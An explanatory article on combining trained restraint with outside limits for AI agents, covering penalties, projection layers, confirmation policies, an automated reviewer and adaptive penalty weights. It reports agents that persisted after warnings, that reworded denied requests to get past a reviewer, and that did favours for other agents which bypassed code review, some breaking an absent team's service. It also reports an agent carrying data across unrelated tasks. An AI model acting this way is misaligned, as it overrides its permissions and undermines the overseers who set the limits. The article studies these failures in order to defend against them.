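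Even when the right weight exists, it may not determine the agent's behaviour. At a charge of 0.4, always rewriting, never doing anything and the random mixture all score the same. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with an agent that monitors two regions. The agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base.

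The best policy is to toss a coin at every step, which gives each of the three places a third of the time. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step at the base and a fixed number of points for each step in a region. If both regions are worth less than 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If one region is worth more than 1 and more than the other, the agent goes there and never leaves. If both are worth exactly 1, every policy earns the same, including staying in one region forever. So no fixed point values make the right behavior the only optimal one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by letting the point values keep changing while the agent runs.

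The equivalence between a penalty and a limit can fail when nobody knows exactly how the environment works. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a policy must perform acceptably across a range of possible environments, and even the best penalty weight doesn't reproduce the result of the limit. The difference disappears only when the range contains a single environment. This is a serious limitation for general agents, because their designers rarely know in detail where people will use them.

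### Building the limit into the network

A limit can hold for every output and still be part of the policy. A projection layer does this by converting whatever the network produces into a permitted output, usually the nearest one. Suppose the model holds 0.20 in the fund and the cap allows a new holding between 0.15 and 0.25. Raw outputs of 0.30 and 0.50 then both become 0.25.

Reducing the network's raw output to the cap whenever it exceeds it guarantees that the decision stays within the limit, but makes training harder. If the raw output moves from 0.50 to 0.49, the decision stays at 0.25 and the score doesn't change, so the training procedure has no signal for which way to adjust the network. With many assets, training loses this signal only in some directions, but that can still slow or misdirect learning.

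In Schneider and Kuhn's layer, the decision moves closer to the edge the further the raw output is from the layer's fixed point, but never reaches it. With one possible setting and a fixed point of 0.20, a raw output of 0.30 becomes 0.2375 and one of 0.50 becomes 0.2475. Even a small change in the raw output changes the decision slightly, so training still has a signal to learn from.

In the portfolio test, the network with this layer had an average turnover of 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the nearest-point method and 0.11 for a network without the cap on holdings, all with the same trading cost in the objective. The low turnover may come from the layer's pull towards a fixed point, which also dampens day-to-day changes. A layer that follows the same line but stops exactly at the edge had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60, between those of the other two capped designs.

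The advantage was smaller in a second test, where the network distributed vehicles among 150 city zones. The nearest-point method served 72% of demand, and all the other methods served 84%. The permitted region grew and shrank as the number of vehicles changed over time. Schneider and Kuhn scaled each problem to the same fixed shape, which worked because only the region's size changed.

When the best decision lies exactly on the edge of the permitted range, the layer's output can approach it but never reach it. The layer also changes outputs that were already permitted. With the setting above, a raw output of 0.24 becomes about 0.223. The network has to learn to compensate, so the layer is unsuitable for adding to a network trained without it.

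A projection layer gives a much stronger guarantee than a penalty in training, since no input can make the network exceed the cap. But the guarantee covers only the network's outputs. Knight Capital's losses came from software that multiplied orders after customers had placed them, and a projection layer in a trading model would not have stopped the extra orders.

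## Using trained restraint and outside limits together

The argument for using trained restraint and outside limits together is that each covers what the other misses. Training makes harmful actions rarer but doesn't rule them out, so a sandbox is useful for blocking the stray deletion that a well-trained agent still attempts now and then. The sandbox blocks only some harmful actions, and training makes the agent less likely to delete files that the sandbox doesn't protect.

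Adding an outside check to trained restraint helps less when both fail in the same cases. Suppose training prevents nine in ten harmful actions, and an outside check blocks nine in ten. If the check also blocks nine in ten of the actions that training fails to prevent, only one in a hundred gets through. If it misses all of those actions, one in ten gets through, the same as with training alone. Some overlap seems likely, because an ambiguous request can mislead both an agent and whoever checks its work.

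### GPT-6 Astra's workplace tests

OpenAI tested its models on office tasks involving email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. It designed the tasks to be easy to get wrong, with vague instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each one had a safe solution. Each model worked with and without a confirmation policy, which lists when the agent must stop and get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. The table shows how often the models caused unintended outcomes.

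| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Replacing Sol with Astra cut the rate of unintended outcomes by 82%, and giving Sol the policy cut it by 57%. If the two improvements were independent, the policy would also have cut Astra's rate by 57%, to about 1.4%. The policy actually cut Astra's rate by only about an eighth, to 3.0%.

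The overlap is clearest in unauthorized transactions. The policy lowered Sol's rate from 38.0% to 7.4%, but Astra's was already 6.8% without it and fell only to 4.3%. For leaks of private data, the policy lowered Sol's rate from 14.1% to 8.8% but didn't lower Astra's, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Perhaps Astra's remaining leaks happen when it fails to detect that it is disclosing anything, in which case a rule about when to ask wouldn't help.

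The confirmation policy is a set of instructions that OpenAI trained Astra to follow. It isn't an outside limit, because it can't block a purchase if the model doesn't follow it. The table therefore compares a model's trained restraint with the same model's restraint after a written reminder. A spending cap might overlap less with training, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but the table can't show how much a cap would add.

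The table also doesn't isolate the effect of training for restraint. Astra is more capable than Sol, so it may make fewer mistakes simply because it understands the applications better. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs behind the table, and the gap between 3.4% and 3.0% could be chance. It also doesn't report how many tasks the agents completed or how often they interrupted the user, so it's unclear whether the policy made them less useful.

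### Adding a separate reviewer

Auto-review comes closer to an outside limit. When a Codex agent tries to do something that the sandbox forbids, a second agent decides whether to allow it. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the sandbox permits 9,280 without review. The reviewer approves 713 of the remaining 720 and denies 7. After these denials, the main agent finds a safer way to continue in four cases and stops to ask the user in three.

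The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results with and without this reviewer on computer tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misbehavior.

| | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Independent safeguards would have reduced the rate to about 0.5%. The reviewer cut Sol's rate by 80% but Astra's by only 25%, so the overlap also appears with a check the agent doesn't control.

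This comparison has its own problems. OpenAI compared its models with those of other companies in a simpler research setup than Codex, and it warns that error rates there can differ from those in Codex. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement for business customers also attributes the further improvement to confirmation and automated review together, so the reviewer may not account for all of it.

Still, the overlap makes sense because the reviewer is also a language model and has to interpret the same request as the agent. When OpenAI later tested a version of Auto-review on deliberately difficult cases, the reviewer was somewhat weaker where it was unclear whether the user had authorized an action. Agents are also most likely to make mistakes in those cases. A fixed spending cap doesn't have this weakness, but it can't approve an unusual purchase that the user wants.

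Sol with the reviewer did worse than Astra without it, which favors training restraint in. But a company can add a reviewer to a model it already uses, and adding one to Sol would have prevented most of its unintended outcomes in this test.

### Why limits work better on a cooperative agent

After a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol persisted in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. This difference matters for outside limits because few of them are perfect, and an agent that keeps looking for a way around a limit has more chances to find a flaw than one that accepts a refusal.

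Auto-review gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In tests on synthetic examples, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions in which an overeager agent would have transferred data, weakened security or done something irreversible. It missed 9.7%. If an agent rewords a denied request and tries up to three times, and the reviewer judges each version independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

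1 − 0.903³ = 0.26

or 26%. The real figure is probably lower, since a reviewer that denied one version of a command is likely to deny the next, but persistence clearly makes an imperfect check weaker.

Codex therefore limits persistence too. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the program interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials or ten within the last 50 reviews. The denial message tells the agent to continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise to stop and ask. A cooperative agent can make good use of that message. In OpenAI's internal use, agents found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of denials.

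Clear limits also make trained restraint more reliable. Astra attacked far fewer outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation when the instructions ruled out internet access. OpenAI found something similar in a test of dots, always-on agents powered by Astra, where the permissions or the scope of the task changed while the agent was working. The dots responded correctly in all 17 cases where the change in permission was explicit.

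They did less well when they had to work out the boundaries for themselves. In another test, a dot carried out a series of related tasks, and what it was allowed to do often changed between them without the user saying so. With five tasks between the first and the last, OpenAI flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs. With ten tasks in between, the rate was 19.7%. None of the violations was severe. Some of the increase may reflect having more chances to make a mistake, but an agent that works for weeks will have many more.

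### Agents that help each other around a limit

*The Helpful Agent Problem* describes agents that obey an enforced limit and still defeat its purpose. Two agents work on separate tasks in the same codebase. Each owns certain files, and the software rejects its edits to any others. An agent that needs a change to a file it doesn't own has to ask a reviewer. Early in each run, the reviewer stops responding.

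In one experiment, an agent couldn't finish its task without a change to another agent's file. The file's owner was free to make the change, but gained no points from it and hadn't been told to help. Across four language models, the owner still did at least one such favor in 58.8% of runs. No agent broke a file permission, but the favors bypassed the review that was supposed to protect everyone else.

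Some tasks are traps in which the obvious change breaks a service owned by an absent third team. Suppose the requesting agent needs a page size of 1,000, but the shared limit is 100. Raising that limit affects every service that uses it, while adding a separate setting for the requester harms nobody.

The researchers tried several remedies on GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest model of that generation, using 200 trap tasks for each. As mentioned earlier, a penalty for harming the absent team cut the harmful share of favors from 43.9% to 24.1% but also made favors less common. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

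| | Harmful favors | Harmless favors | No favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 68 | 87 | 45 |
| Penalty | 34 | 107 | 59 |
| Feedback naming the files responsible | 42 | 123 | 35 |
| Feedback naming the exact change responsible | 36 | 138 | 26 |

The researchers put the penalty in the agents' instructions and did not use it in training. It was a scoring rule that deducted 10 points from both agents for every failed test of an absent team's service, and the agents saw a running record of their losses. Nothing blocked harmful edits. The experiment therefore measures how a finished model responds to a stated penalty, and provides little evidence about penalties in a training objective.

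With the penalty, the owner agent often still helped but chose a safer change, such as the separate page-size setting. In other cases it stopped helping. Without the penalty, one owner added a harmless exception to a rule on how long to keep records. With it, the owner approved the same proposal in words but didn't make the change. An impact penalty that is weighted too heavily also prevents useful actions.

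Feedback that carried no points led to about as few harmful favors as the penalty did, and to more harmless ones. Before each task, the agents learned which of the other teams' tests had failed on the previous task and which files had caused the failures. The more precise version also identified the line or item responsible. The penalty record gave only the number of failures, so an agent knew it had done harm but had to guess how. The researchers did not test the penalty and the feedback together, although that combination seems promising.

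An increase in favors isn't necessarily an improvement, because every favor bypassed the review. Other versions of the experiment were designed to stop favors altogether. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer didn't work, because owners saw the requests in the shared channel and volunteered. Telling agents to make only the changes their own tasks needed reduced favors to zero, but the agents that depended on a favor could no longer finish their work.

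Keeping the reviewer available was much more effective. In a separate set of 100 tasks, favors fell from 54% to zero, and the share of requesting agents that passed their tests rose from 54% to 93%. The reviewer was a script that approved only safe changes, and a real one would be slower and make mistakes. Even so, the result suggests that a limit needs a workable way to get legitimate exceptions approved.

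### Adjusting the penalty while the agent works

A designer can also combine a penalty with outside control by letting a separate program change the penalty's weight during use, as Overman and Bayati did in 2026 with a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation. Their update rule comes from Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, who prove that it keeps average harm close to a chosen target. With the sign arranged so that a higher weight means more caution, the rule is

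new weight = old weight + η × (loss − target)

Suppose the target is 10% and η, which sets the size of the adjustments, is 0.5. A harmful action with a loss of 1 then raises the weight by 0.45, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05. The agent can choose between a safe method and a shortcut that scores 1.2 points more but counts as one unit of change. The agent takes the shortcut whenever the weight is below 1.2.

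| Action | Weight before | Choice | Result | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Shortcut | No harm | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | Shortcut | Harm | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.40 | Safe method | No harm | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.35 | Safe method | No harm | 1.30 |
| 5 | 1.30 | Safe method | No harm | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.25 | Safe method | No harm | 1.20 |
| 7 | 1.20 | Safe method | No harm | 1.15 |
| 8 | 1.15 | Shortcut | | |

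The guarantee follows from adding up the changes. After t actions, the weight has moved by η times the difference between the total loss and t times the target. Rearranging gives

average loss = target + (final weight − starting weight) / (η × t)

Once the weight reaches 1.2, the agent always chooses the safe method and the weight falls. The weight therefore can't keep rising, and the last term shrinks as t grows. For this example, the bound Lekeufack and colleagues prove is 10% plus 1.4/t, which is 11.4% after 100 actions and 10.14% after 1,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as a high enough weight eventually makes the agent safe, so it doesn't cover an agent with no safe option.

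The method also worked when Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a trading agent. Each hour, the agent buys or short-sells a share if its forecast is certain enough, and otherwise does nothing. The rule adjusts how certain the forecast has to be. The researchers limited total losses from losing hours to 25% a year, and the agent stayed within that limit over five simulated years, whether its forecasts were slightly useful or slightly misleading. The simulation had no trading costs, so it can't show how well the rule would work alongside a turnover penalty.

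### Average harm and rare disasters

A system can meet a guarantee about its average behavior and still have a serious accident. In another test, a simulated robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from real recordings. The adjustable weight set how much priority the robot gave to keeping away from people, and the target was an average distance of at least two meters from the nearest person. With the smallest η, the average was 3.3 meters, but the robot still came within 0.61 meters of someone, and the researchers counted a collision.

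With larger values of η, the robot reacted faster, had no collisions, and reached its destination in about 16 to 17 seconds instead of 20. A robot that ignored pedestrians took under 9 seconds but collided with one, and the most cautious robot never arrived. The adjustable weight was clearly better than either extreme, but choosing η still took some trial and error, and with a bad choice the robot hit a person.

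Rare disasters are harder to control, because the rule allows more risk after a clean record. Suppose the same shortcut can destroy a user's files, and the target is one disaster per 1,000 actions. With η at 0.5, each clean action now lowers the weight by 0.0005. If the weight starts at a cautious 2, the agent uses the safe method for about 1,600 actions, until the weight drops below 1.2, and then tries the shortcut. The clean record provides no evidence that the shortcut is safe, because the agent had never used it.

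If the shortcut destroys the files, the weight jumps by almost 0.5, and the agent returns to the safe method for about 1,000 actions before trying the shortcut again. The rule is working as designed, since the target was one disaster per 1,000 actions.

A target of zero would stop the cycle, because the weight would never fall. But the rule still couldn't prevent the first disaster if the starting weight was too low, and every minor mistake would make the agent permanently more cautious. A designer could instead set a floor for the weight. The bound on average harm would still hold, because a floor can only add caution, but the designer would have to choose the floor without having seen the disaster it is meant to prevent.

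An outside limit is more useful here. If the system keeps a backup that the agent can't delete, the user spends an hour restoring files after the shortcut instead of losing them. This harm is small enough to happen many times without ruining anyone, so the rule has a chance to learn from it.
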